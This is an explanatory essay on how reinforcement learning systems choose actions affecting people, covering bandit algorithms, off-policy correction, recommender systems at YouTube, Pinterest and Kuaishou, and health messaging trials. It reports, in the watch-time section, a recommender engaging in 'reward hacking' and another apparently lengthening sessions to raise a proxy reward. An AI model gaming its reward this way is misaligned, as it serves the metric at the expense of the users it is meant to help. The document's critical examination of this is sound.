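# Safety and fairness of reinforcement learning systems that make decisions about people

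## How does reinforcement learning choose what to do to a person?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns what to do by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Many people know it from games such as Go, where a bad move hurts nobody, but developers also apply it to decisions about people. The action may then be recommending a video, choosing a treatment, texting a patient an appointment reminder, or selecting one applicant over another, and the system learns by trial and error on the people it makes decisions about. This raises questions of safety, because the system may harm people while it is learning or through what it eventually learns to do. It also raises questions of fairness, because some people bear the errors and others benefit from what the system learned from those errors. Both depend on how the system picks an action, which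 can mostly be explained with a little arithmetic.

### Rewards, policies and missing outcomes

At each step the system faces a situation, takes one of the available *actions* and receives a *reward*, a number that its designers chose to represent success. For an appointment reminder, the reward could be 1 if the patient turns up and 0 if not; for a video feed such as YouTube's, it could be minutes watched. The goal is to make the total reward over time as large as possible, and anything the designers left out of the reward does not count toward that total. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Someone may write it by hand ("always send a text"), or a system may learn it from results. It may involve chance, such as a 90% probability of a text and a 10% probability of a phone call.

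Learning a good policy is hard because the learner never sees what most of its possible actions would have done. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who treats one patient after another and observes the effect of the treatment prescribed, but not the effects the other treatments would have had. This is called *partial feedback*. An investor who picks one stock each morning has an easier problem, because in the evening the investor can look up how all the others did. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls the doctor's situation bandit feedback and keeps "partial feedback" for cases between these two, such as a shop that makes a sale at one price and can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price.

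A system with partial feedback therefore has to take some actions that do not currently look best, to learn how good they are. This is called *exploration*. Researchers usually measure how well a system explores by its *regret*, the reward it lost compared with always taking the best action. The operators of a live service cannot calculate its regret, because it depends on success rates they do not know. Researchers calculate regret in simulations, where they set the success rates themselves, or prove mathematical limits on it.

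The simplest setting for all this is the *bandit* problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different unknown payouts and must decide which levers to pull. Each choice earns a reward but does not change the next situation. The gambling story came later than the original application, which according to Slivkins was the design of "ethical" medical trials that would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

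### Two reminders

Suppose a clinic has two appointment reminders, one that works for 30% of people and one that works for 50%, but doesn't know these rates. It tries each reminder on one person and from then on always sends the one with the better average so far, a method that researchers call *greedy*. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the worse reminder works on the first person who gets it and the better one fails on the first person who gets it. The worse reminder's average will then always be above the better one's average of zero, so the clinic never sends the better one again. Over the next 1,000 people, it gets about 300 successes instead of about 500, and it can't tell from its records that it chose the worse reminder.

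Foster and Rakhlin give a textbook example of the same problem. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy system that tries each once has a 1/4 chance of getting stuck on the first action, which is worse on average. Foster and Rakhlin attribute this to partial feedback. If every round revealed the reward of every action, the greedy method would do fine.

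The crudest remedy is to force some exploration. Under a rule called *epsilon-greedy*, the system usually takes the action with the best average, but with a small probability (epsilon) it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. Suppose epsilon is 10%. Once the better reminder is known, about 100 people in every 1,000 still get a random choice, and about 50 of them get the worse reminder. Each of those 50 is 20 percentage points less likely to turn up, so the clinic loses about 10 successes but guards against losing 200.

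With a fixed 10% random share, however, the clinic keeps losing 10 successes per 1,000 people even when it no longer has any real doubt about which reminder is better. In every 1,000 people, 50 get the reminder that the clinic itself rates lower, and whether any of them agreed to that is a separate moral question. A designer can reduce the loss by shrinking the random share. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the share shrinks at the right rate as the number of people the system will serve (T) grows, regret grows only in proportion to T to the power 2/3, apart from a slowly growing factor, so the loss per person tends to zero.

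When epsilon-greedy explores, it picks an action at random, regardless of earlier results. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why this is wasteful, using an example with three actions. The system has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. The second action is almost certainly worse than the first, while little is known about the third. Yet when epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to try the second as the third.

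### Exploring where there is doubt

*Upper confidence bounds*, the usual first improvement, replace the average in the greedy rule by an optimistic score. For each action the system computes

score = average reward so far + √( 2 ln(2T²A/δ) / n )

and takes the action with the highest score. Here n is the number of times the system has tried that action, A is the number of actions on the menu, and δ is the risk the designer accepts that one of the margins turns out too narrow. The square root is the margin of error. It is large for an action with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. So an action can win for either of two reasons: its average is high, or it has had so few trials that it might still be very good. In the second case the trial itself narrows the margin, and the action soon stops winning unless it deserves to.

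Foster and Rakhlin prove that the expected loss on any one person is at most the full width of the interval around the chosen action, if the margins hold. Adding these widths gives a total regret of about √(AT), times a logarithmic factor. They also show no method can do better than √(AT) in the worst case. For a million people, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so regret can be much lower than with epsilon-greedy.

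It is less clear that a small clinic would notice the benefit. With the two reminders, 1,000 people and δ at 5%, the margin after 100 sends of a reminder is still about 60 percentage points in each direction, while the reminders differ by only 20 points. A rough calculation, based on the split that makes the two scores equal, has about 210 of the 1,000 people getting the worse reminder, losing about 42 successes. That is more than epsilon-greedy loses once it has found the better reminder. With a million people, about 1,500 get the worse reminder, compared with 50,000 under a fixed 10% random share. Designers do use narrower margins, but the proofs are about long runs and worst cases, which may not describe a given group of patients.

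*Thompson sampling* is the third method and the oldest. For rewards that are either success or failure it runs as follows.

1. For each action, keep a count of successes S and failures F.
2. For each action, draw a random number from the beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. This is a curve between 0 and 1 that describes which success rates are plausible given the counts; it narrows as the counts grow.
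3. Take the action with the highest draw.
4. Observe the result and add one to S or F for that action only.

The system therefore chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If the clinic has sent each reminder to ten people, with three successes for the first and five for the second, the first has about a 19% chance of being better, so the next person gets it with probability 19%. After 100 sends each, with 30 and 50 successes, that probability falls to about 0.2%. Exploration decreases automatically as uncertainty does. In the example with three actions, Russo and colleagues calculate probabilities of 82%, practically 0% and 18%. The second action gets almost no more trials, and nearly all the exploration goes to the third, about which little is known.

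William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for clinical trials in which doctors must divide patients between two treatments. His follow-up, *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), contrasted it with the practice of making no distinction between the treatments up to a certain point and then dropping one entirely. If P is the probability that the first treatment is better, his rule assigns that treatment to a share P of the patients. This makes the risk of wrongly assigning someone to the first treatment equal to the risk of wrongly assigning someone to the second.

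Thompson had no computer, so he simulated the rule without patients, using ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate, and a cardboard box lid folded into a triangle. The order in which the shuffled balls lined up decided the next treatment, and Thompson added balls as results came in. In two runs of 100 trials each, with treatments that succeeded 25% and 50% of the time, the worse treatment was used 23 times in one run and 14 in the other, compared with 50 under an even split. Thompson also reported that the box recovered quickly from deliberately unfavourable starts. Two runs are weak evidence, but later simulations gave similar results. Russo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with three actions that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. By the thousandth trial, Thompson sampling had settled on the best action in the overwhelming majority of simulations, while the greedy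 method often remained stuck on one of the others.

The mathematical guarantees came much later than the method. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a regret bound of order √(KT ln T) for K actions and T decisions, which is close to the best possible. It also describes a way to handle rewards between 0 and 1, such as the share of prescribed pills that a patient took. The system tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads equals the reward, then records heads as a success and tails as a failure.

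### When people differ, and when actions have consequences

A plain bandit looks for one best action for everybody. A *contextual bandit* first receives facts about the person, called the context, and may choose different actions for different people. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are under 40. The reminder with the 30% average works on 50% of the younger patients and 10% of the older ones. The other reminder works on 40% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones. A plain bandit eventually sends the other reminder to everyone and gets 500 successes per 1,000 people. A contextual bandit can learn to send each group the reminder that works better for that group, and gets 550.

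With only two age groups, one could run a separate bandit for each. But no two patients have the same full medical history, so the system needs a statistical model that applies what it learned from some patients to others. The exploration rules still work with such a model. A more recent rule, SquareCB, can use any model's predictions, and it gives an action a lower probability the further its predicted reward is below the best. Foster and Rakhlin consider the theory of contextual bandits essentially complete, at least for worst-case questions, and they list documented deployments of SquareCB at Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel company Expedia.

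Both kinds of bandit assume that what the system does to one person leaves the next situation as it was. That is reasonable when each person appears once. It is doubtful when the same person comes back every day, because a patient who gets too many messages may mute them all. A *Markov decision process* drops the assumption. Each action earns a reward and also changes the situation, or *state*, in which the system takes its next action; the model specifies, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The usual goal is to find the policy π with the largest expected discounted reward:

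J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E means the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as a reward now. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90% as much.

The discount factor, γ, can change what the system does to people. Imagine an insistent message that gets 60% of patients to act on the first day but irritates them so much that only 20% respond on any later day. A gentle message gets 50% every day. The insistent message does better if only a single day counts, as in a bandit. With γ at 0.9 and the same message every day, the insistent message yields 0.6 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.4 discounted successes per patient and the gentle one yields 5. The gentle message scores higher whenever γ is above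 0.25. Looking further ahead favors the kinder message here, but any change in a person that raises later reward increases the total, whether or not the change is good for the person.

One common method for such a process, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the new state. Over many updates, a late reward raises the estimates for the early actions that led to it. Other methods skip these estimates and adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when good results follow. The guarantees for all these methods are much weaker than for bandits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the algorithms have no general guarantee of reaching the best policy once there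 are too many states to list in a table, and that they can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. Foster and Rakhlin say it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration methods help in practice in these longer problems.

### Learning from records

Exploring on live patients is slow and sometimes indefensible, so developers often start from existing data. The clinic may have years of records of which reminder each patient got and whether they turned up. The policy that chose those reminders is called the *behaviour policy*. It could be an earlier algorithm or the habits of the reception staff. The records show what happened under the old mix of actions, but the clinic wants to know what would happen under a new one.

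The standard correction is the *importance weight*, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy sent the better reminder to 10% of people and the new policy would send it to 80%. Each recorded person who got the better reminder then has weight 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and each person who got the other has weight 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. If the better reminder succeeds 50% of the time and the other 30%, a log of 1,000 people should contain about 50 successes among the 100 who got the better reminder and 270 among the other 900. With these counts, the weighted total is 50 × 8 + 270 × (0.2 / 0.9) = 460, so the clinic can estimate a 46% success rate for the new policy without running it. This matches the policy's true success rate, which is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%.

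The drawback is that 100 people now represent 800. If 60 of them had succeeded by chance instead of 50, the estimate would have risen from 46% to 54%. If the old policy never sent a particular reminder, the weight would require division by zero, and no calculation on the records can recover what would have happened had it been sent. Exploration therefore has a second use, because random choices recorded with their probabilities let people assess a different policy later. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling both provide such records, but upper confidence bounds, at least in the basic form, do not, because the rule picks one action with certainty at any given moment.

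Rawat points out that the recorded probability of an action is mathematically the same as what statisticians call a propensity, the chance that a given patient receives a given treatment. The old warning that propensity weights can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment therefore applies here too. If receptionists phoned the patients who sounded unreliable and didn't record that impression, the phone call will look less effective in the records than it is, even after weighting.

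### What a system that only predicts does not do

Much of the public debate about algorithms and people concerns prediction, such as scoring how likely a patient is to miss an appointment. Such a system learns from a dataset it is given and has no control over how the data were produced. Its errors are also easier to find, because one can compare each score with whether the patient turned up.

Predicting what will happen to a person is not enough to decide what to do. One patient may have an 80% chance of missing an appointment whichever reminder the clinic sends, while another may have a 50% chance with one reminder and 20% with the other. Ranking patients by risk puts the first patient on top, but the choice of reminder only makes a difference for the second. To learn that, the clinic needs data on what happened when someone sent different reminders to similar patients.

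In practice, the line between prediction and reinforcement learning is less clear. Once a clinic uses its scores to decide who gets a call, and then retrains the model on the results, the scores are part of a policy that shapes the data. Russo and colleagues describe the greedy method as fitting a model to past data and then taking the action that the model rates best, and they call it perhaps the most common approach to such problems. So an organisation may be running a greedy bandit on its clients while describing it as a prediction tool. Even if it never set out to experiment on anyone, it can still keep choosing the worse reminder.

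## How is it used to recommend content?

A video service uses a prediction tool as a policy when it shows each user the videos with the highest predicted clicks or watch time. To make this an explicit reinforcement learning problem, engineers usually describe it as a Markov decision process. The state is the information the service has about the user, mainly which items it has shown and how the user responded. The action is the next item or page of items to show. The reward is a number calculated from the response, such as 1 for a click, the minutes watched, or a weighted sum that includes likes. The service then adds the item and the response to the user's history, which gives the next state.

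This forces the designers to account for the items the service never showed. It also lets the system credit an item for what the user does later, not only for an immediate click. Published experiments give fairly good evidence that accounting for unshown items helps, but much weaker evidence that crediting items for later behavior does.

### YouTube's system

The best-documented case is YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a learned policy with millions of possible actions, one for each video it could recommend. A neural network processes the user's history in order and condenses it into a list of numbers, which the policy uses to compute the probability of recommending each video. The reward is zero if the user does not click a recommended video, and otherwise depends on what the user did. The system adds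 up these rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation in the early evening can get credit for what the user watches later that night. The learning method, REINFORCE, makes a recorded recommendation more probable the larger this total was.

The system was one of many "candidate generators", each of which nominated videos. A separate ranking model then chose among the nominations for the home page and the side panel.

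Programs that learn games can play against themselves millions of times, but Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of YouTube's users unworkable, so the only way to find out how well a recommendation would do was to show it to somebody. They trained the policy mostly on logs from other recommenders, so it could easily reproduce those recommenders' biases. They tested this in a simulation with ten items valued from 1 to 10, where the old policy showed the worst item most often and the best item least often. Without any correction, the new policy ended up showing each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best item then got under 5% of the recommendations, the same as the worst, and the average reward was 5.5, the same as choosing at random. With importance weights, which correct for how often the old policy showed each item, the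 new policy learned to choose the best item every time.

Using these weights on the real service required some compromises. YouTube had no record of how likely its many recommenders had been to make each choice, so the network also had to estimate these probabilities from the logs. A full correction would multiply together the weights for a recommendation and all the later ones that contributed to its reward, and such products can become enormous. Chen and colleagues used only the weight of the recommendation itself and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52%, probably because the policy had begun to favor a few recorded videos that happened to do well.

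A further correction deals with the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. A policy that learns to pick the single best video puts nearly all its probability on that one and loses track of which video is second best. Suppose instead that the system fills a page with K independent draws from the policy. A video with probability π on each draw then appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training the policy to improve this probability multiplies each update by

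λ = K(1 − π)^(K − 1)

YouTube used K = 16. For a video with a tiny probability, the multiplier is close to 16, so a good result raises its chances quickly. A video with a 20% chance on each draw already has a 97% chance of appearing on the page, and its multiplier is only 0.56, which leaves room for other videos. The derivation assumes that the user engages with at most one video on the page and that a video's value does not depend on the others shown. The second assumption seems doubtful for a page of near-duplicates.

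The system also has to explore. Epsilon-greedy would occasionally pick a video at random from millions, and Chen and colleagues ruled it out because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations. Their system instead finds the videos to which the policy assigns the highest probability, always returns the top few, and fills the remaining places by drawing at random from the others in that group, favouring the more probable ones. This limits the harm a random choice can do, but a video that the model wrongly rates very low will hardly ever be shown, so the system will collect little data that could correct the error.

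### What the live tests found

Chen and colleagues first added the random draws without training on the resulting data, and saw no significant change in watch time. They then split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups got recommendations with no random element, from a model trained on data from those two groups. The third group got recommendations with random draws, from a model trained on data from that group and the 90% group. Both models had the same amount of training data, but the second model's data included the results of more unusual choices. Watch time in the third group was 0.07% higher, or about two and a half seconds more for someone who watches an hour a day. Only 5% of users had supplied data from random draws, and the researchers expected a larger gain once everyone did.

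Adding importance weights had a much more visible effect on what the system nominated. The share of nominations from outside the top ranks, meaning videos that the uncorrected model nominated less often, nearly tripled. Watch time did not change significantly, but the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. The correction for whole pages then raised watch time by 0.85%, or about 30 seconds per hour, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. Chen and colleagues counted both results as improvements, even though the number of videos viewed rose in one test and fell in the other. It is unclear what they would have counted as less enjoyment, other than a fall in both measures.

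Rawat points out that these gains cannot simply be added up, because each test used the previous version of the system as its comparison. More importantly, no test compared the system with an otherwise identical one that ignored later rewards, so the gains may come entirely from better use of the logs and better pages. Rawat also notes that the paper reports no safeguards for safety, quality or diversity.

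### Newer systems that look ahead

RecoMind, a system from Pinterest (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of looking ahead. It turns an existing recommendation model into a simulated user that predicts whether a person would watch, save or hide a video, or leave the app. The new policy trains on these predictions, so its exploration does not annoy real users. The reward is the predicted probability that the user saves the video. With a discount factor of 0.75, a save five videos later counts for about a quarter as much as a save now.

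A live test on 40 million users compared RecoMind with a policy that chose videos by the same predicted probability of a save but did not look ahead. RecoMind increased videos watched by 8.85%, videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, and saves by 3.69%. These effects are large for this field, but the comparison policy was probably easy to beat, since a ranker that also considered predicted watching might have done better. Saves rose least, even though the reward counted only saves, and saves per video watched fell by almost 5%. One explanation is that a policy rewarded for total saves over a session gains by making the session longer. The simulation had also predicted 2.5% fewer hidden videos, but the published live results include no figure for hides.

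*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that looks further ahead, across separate visits. The state describes one user's relationship with one video author, including how long the user has watched that author and how many gifts the user has sent. The rewards are clicks, effective views, follows and gifts, which bring in revenue. The action only changes a weight on the existing ranking model's score. The logs were too short to follow most of these relationships, and the researchers could link consecutive interactions only 47% of the time, so they trained the system on predicted next states. They report higher user satisfaction and profits in live tests.

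AI VK, a company in Moscow, has applied the YouTube approach to whole listening sessions. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) used a public music dataset with five billion interactions. The reward for each track is 1 if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction they hear. A like therefore counts as much as ten complete listens, but listeners liked only about 1% of tracks. The system multiplies up to ten importance weights, covering the current recommendation and the ones after it, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only one.

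The results come only from off-policy evaluation. Depending on the evaluation method, the estimated session reward was 0.2%, 2% or 10% higher than for a model trained only to predict which tracks people would like or hear to the end. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates cannot fully replace a live test.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning proper?

Rawat describes a useful check in Horizon, Facebook's reinforcement learning platform, for whether a simpler method is enough. Ordinary prediction is enough if nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, and a bandit is enough if no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward. Facebook used Horizon to decide whether to send or drop a notification, where much of the value comes long after the decision. The reward included a penalty for sending. The resulting policy replaced a prediction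 system for some notifications and, according to Facebook, increased activity and meaningful interactions.

Many recent systems that use reinforcement learning methods do not look ahead in this way. The best known is OneRec, which Kuaishou described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). It represents each video as a short sequence of symbols and generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. It first learns to imitate the older recommender by predicting the videos that users were shown. In the reinforcement learning stage, it generates 512 candidate videos for each of a small sample of users. A second model, the reward model, scores each candidate for that user, and training makes OneRec more likely to generate the videos with above-average scores.

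The score combines predictions such as whether the user will click, like or watch for a long time. It rates one video at one moment and does not account for the user's state afterwards. Matveev and colleagues therefore say that OneRec achieves consistency with a ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward. This seems right for the first version, which is closer to a contextual bandit whose rewards come from another model's predictions.

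OneRec was still commercially useful. In a one-week test on feeds with 400 million daily users, people spent about as much time in the app with OneRec alone as with the old system, although likes and follows fell by 2% to 3%. When the reward model also picked the final videos from OneRec's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54% on the main feed and 1.24% on the lighter version of the app. The reinforcement learning stage alone contributed about a quarter of a percent.

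The second version, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), partly answers the objection by basing the reward on what users did. The system compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length. Roughly the top quarter count as +1, an explicit dislike counts as −1, and training ignores everything else. This removes the dependence on a ranking model, but each video still gets its reward from its own viewing. The report acknowledges that the system uses written rules to link short-term to long-term returns and does not yet optimise long-term value directly.

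In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues train a model to recommend the next item using rewards from a fixed "teacher" model, and test it on public datasets. A good score from such a teacher does not guarantee that users will engage more. In live tests reported in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one version trained on a reward model's scores changed the main engagement measure by 0.09%, which was not statistically significant. Another version, which used those scores only where they seemed reliable, raised the measure by 0.43%. The tests ran in different weeks against different comparison systems, so they do not show which version is better.

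Nobody outside the companies can say what share of recommendations comes from systems that optimise for long-term results. Outside games, robotics and language models, Rawat finds that real-world uses of reinforcement learning are rare and seldom well documented. Judging by the published cases, its training methods are more widely used than its long-term objective. This matters for safety because a system that maximises the response to one video has less scope to steer a person over weeks than one whose reward covers those weeks, though it can still have unplanned long-term effects.

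### What watch time shows

Engineers like watch time because every view has one, whereas likes and follows are rare. It is also closely related to what the companies want. The OneRec-V2 report calls time in the app its most important measure and treats other measures as reference values for user experience.

Kuaishou's own experiments show how watch time can mislead. In one series of tests, the OneRec engineers rewarded the system only for the predicted probability that a user would watch a video through. In one setting, this training raised watch time from 1.6% to 3.2% above the old system's level, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4% to 10% below it. The engineers warned that gains in watch time do not necessarily mean good recommendations. In another test, a change in training raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. They attributed this to slight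 "reward hacking", meaning the system had found ways to score well without achieving what the score was supposed to measure.

They also found that OneRec, without a filter, showed many more videos from "content farms", which mostly repost and clip other people's material. When they reduced the reward for such videos, exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed about the same. If the engineers were right that these videos made the service worse, watch time did not reflect it. When OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group, likes, comments and time in the app rose compared with the first version, even though views of new videos fell by 45% on the main feed and 37% on the lighter one.

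Platforms can also ask people whether they are satisfied. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) placed the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some Kuaishou videos. People who said they were satisfied had watched and interacted with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people had done so less, so watch time does tell us something about satisfaction. But Kuaishou shows the question on only about 0.5% of views, and people click on under 2% of those questions, which leaves fewer than 100 answers per million views. Li and colleagues developed a way to train on these few answers without the much larger volume of behavioural data outweighing them, and report that it improved satisfaction measures in live tests.

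Papers differ, however, in what they count as a measure of satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which also describes tests on a short-video platform, lists watch time and time in the app among its "user satisfaction metrics" and treats gains on them as evidence of better alignment with true satisfaction. By that definition, a system that keeps people watching longer counts as satisfying them.

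Even the questionnaire is limited. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it. It also covers only a single video. Someone could honestly answer "satisfied" fifty times in an evening and still wish they had stopped after ten videos, and neither watch time nor the questionnaire would record that regret.

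## How is it used in health care and public services, and does it help?

In health care, designers can often choose a reward, such as steps walked or pills taken, that is closer than watch time to what people want for themselves. But they have far fewer people to learn from. YouTube has enough users for its engineers to report a 0.07% change in watch time, whereas many health trials have fewer than 300 participants. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that exploration can harm or burden people, and that someone who gets badly timed messages may delete the app, after which the system can no longer learn from them or help them.

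Reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment, warfarin dosing and hiring is much discussed but has rarely been used in practice. Researchers have studied these applications largely with existing records. Di, Petch and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Health Coaching for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Using Machine Learning*, likewise learned a coaching policy from the records of 177 patients but did not use it on anyone.

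The systems that have acted on real people do either *personalisation* or *allocation*. In personalisation, the system chooses what suits each person, and a good choice for one takes nothing away from the others. For example, a clinic might text all its patients and vary only the wording. In allocation, the system distributes something scarce. If the clinic has 100 patients and only enough staff to phone ten of them, calling one patient means not calling another. A mistake then also hurts whoever should have had the call, and the system can raise its total reward by passing over people who it predicts would benefit only a little.

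### Prompts to walk

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to be more active. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the learning algorithm in the app's second version. Five times a day, the system decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment, using information such as the user's location, the temperature and recent activity. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes.

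In an earlier study, 37 inactive adults received suggestions for six weeks, with a fixed probability of 30% at each decision time. Suggestions had less effect the longer people were in the study, and when people had recently received many. Liao and colleagues therefore gave the new system a "dosage" score. At each decision time, the system multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received a suggestion since the last decision. A suggestion counts half as much after about 14 decision times, or nearly three days.

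Each night the system updates two estimates for the user: how much a suggestion increases walking in a given situation, and how much it reduces later walking at the current dosage. It then uses a form of Thompson sampling, in which the probability of sending a suggestion is the probability that the increase exceeds the later reduction. The starting estimates come from the earlier study's data. The designers kept the probability of sending away from 0 and 1 so that researchers could analyse the data afterwards. The system sends nothing if the sensors indicate that the user may be driving.

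*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists three HeartSteps trials with learning algorithms, which had 59, 60 and 79 participants and followed each of them for six to twelve months. These trials randomise whether a person gets a suggestion at a given moment, so comparing moments with and without one shows whether a suggestion gets people walking in the next half hour. It is much harder to tell from such data whether people walk more over the whole year, or whether the learning system does better than sending suggestions with a fixed 30% chance. Users may also get different patterns of suggestions by luck, because the algorithm involves chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) proposes checking for this by resampling the data.

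The DIAMANTE trial compared text messages chosen by reinforcement learning with messages chosen at random. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, fewer than the planned 276. For 24 weeks, one group got daily texts selected by a contextual bandit, which started with random choices and learned over time which texts increased the next day's steps. A second group got random texts from the same collection, and a third got only a weekly question about their mood.

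According to the trial's statistical model, daily steps rose by 19% in the group with learned messages, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the third group. But the group with learned messages started lowest. The groups' final levels, calculated from the same model, were about 3,800, 3,760 and 3,620 steps a day, respectively. Much of the larger gain was therefore catching up, and people who happen to walk unusually little at the start of a study tend to walk more later without any help. The model also gave each person a separate starting level but not a separate trend, which tends to make differences in trend look more certain than they are.

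The random policy sent no motivational message 24% of the time, compared with 9% for the learned policy. Some of the effect, if there was one, may have come from sending more messages rather than better ones.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger trial. It randomly divided 13,463 American users of Fitbit, Google's brand of activity trackers, into four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The other three got one a day from the same collection of about 155. The study chose the theme and time of day at random for one of these groups, and by fixed rules based on a questionnaire for another. A contextual bandit chose them for the last group. Its reward was the number of steps a person took in the 24 hours after a message, relative to their usual level, and the researchers retrained it every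 week on data from everyone in the group.

| Bandit group's extra gain in daily steps, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages chosen by fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

None of the four second-month comparisons that Lee and colleagues had specified as the main test was statistically significant. The comparison between the bandit and no messages was significant, but it was not one of the four. An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, and participants averaged 5,618 steps a day before the trial.

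The analysis also covered only 7,711 people, 57% of those randomised, although the paper reports 68%. The rest withdrew, turned out to be ineligible or had too little data. If the messages affected who kept wearing the tracker, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

Still, this is some of the better evidence that learning can help. Random and rule-based messages were hardly better than no messages, so messaging alone doesn't easily explain the first month's gain. Exploration may have held the bandit back. By the paper's definition, 70% to 80% of its choices were random, though another sentence in the paper implies the reverse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded partly because the system was rewarded only for immediate activity, not for keeping people interested. The dosage score in HeartSteps is meant to address this problem.

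In all three projects, the software automatically chose and sent messages from material that people had prepared or checked. DIAMANTE participants could overrule it simply by replying "STOP", and Fitbit users could do so by turning off notifications.

### Medicines and meals

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, in which 60 patients taking diabetes pills at a Massachusetts hospital received pill bottles whose caps recorded when they took their medicine. For 29 of them, a contextual bandit chose a daily text for six months. It learned each day from its reward, the share of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken. It decided, for example, whether to stress the benefits of the medicine or the dangers of missing it, whether to mention loved ones,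 and whether to report how many days in the past week the patient had taken the medicine. It favoured warnings at first and moved towards neutral and positive messages later.

Patients who got the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the other group, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimate to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). It is hard to be confident about the size of the effect, because the sample had only 60 people and the estimate roughly doubled after adjustment. Patients also varied far more than the researchers had expected when they chose the sample size.

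The bigger problem for judging whether the learning helped is that the comparison group got no motivational texts, so an ordinary daily reminder might have worked as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose the design partly to test the largest effect the programme could have. But they cite an earlier trial with 27 patients, in which messages chosen by a learning system led to more activity and lower blood sugar than sending everyone the same weekly text.

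The paper also reports that message features explained a growing share of the daily variation in pill-taking, eventually over 40%, and presents this as a sign that the system learned to send more effective messages. I would not draw that conclusion from this result alone.

The system chose messages partly based on the patient, so a message's features may also have reflected which patients received it.

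In *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding a bodily result, a smaller rise in blood sugar after a meal, rather than a means to better health such as steps or pills. Their bandit chooses among 60 pieces of advice, each combining a limit on carbohydrates (10 to 100 grams) with a minimum walk after eating (5 to 30 minutes). It first predicts what the person will do when given the advice, since someone told to eat at most 60 grams may eat 70. It then predicts how their blood sugar will respond, so strict advice that nobody follows scores badly.

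The pilot tested a simplified version on six healthy people. They first got random advice, and the system then updated its policy once. Their glucose responses were 23% better on average with the personalised advice than with the random advice. This shows that the method can run outside a simulation, but a test with six people and one update provides little evidence about whether it would help people with diabetes over months or years.

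### A therapist's time

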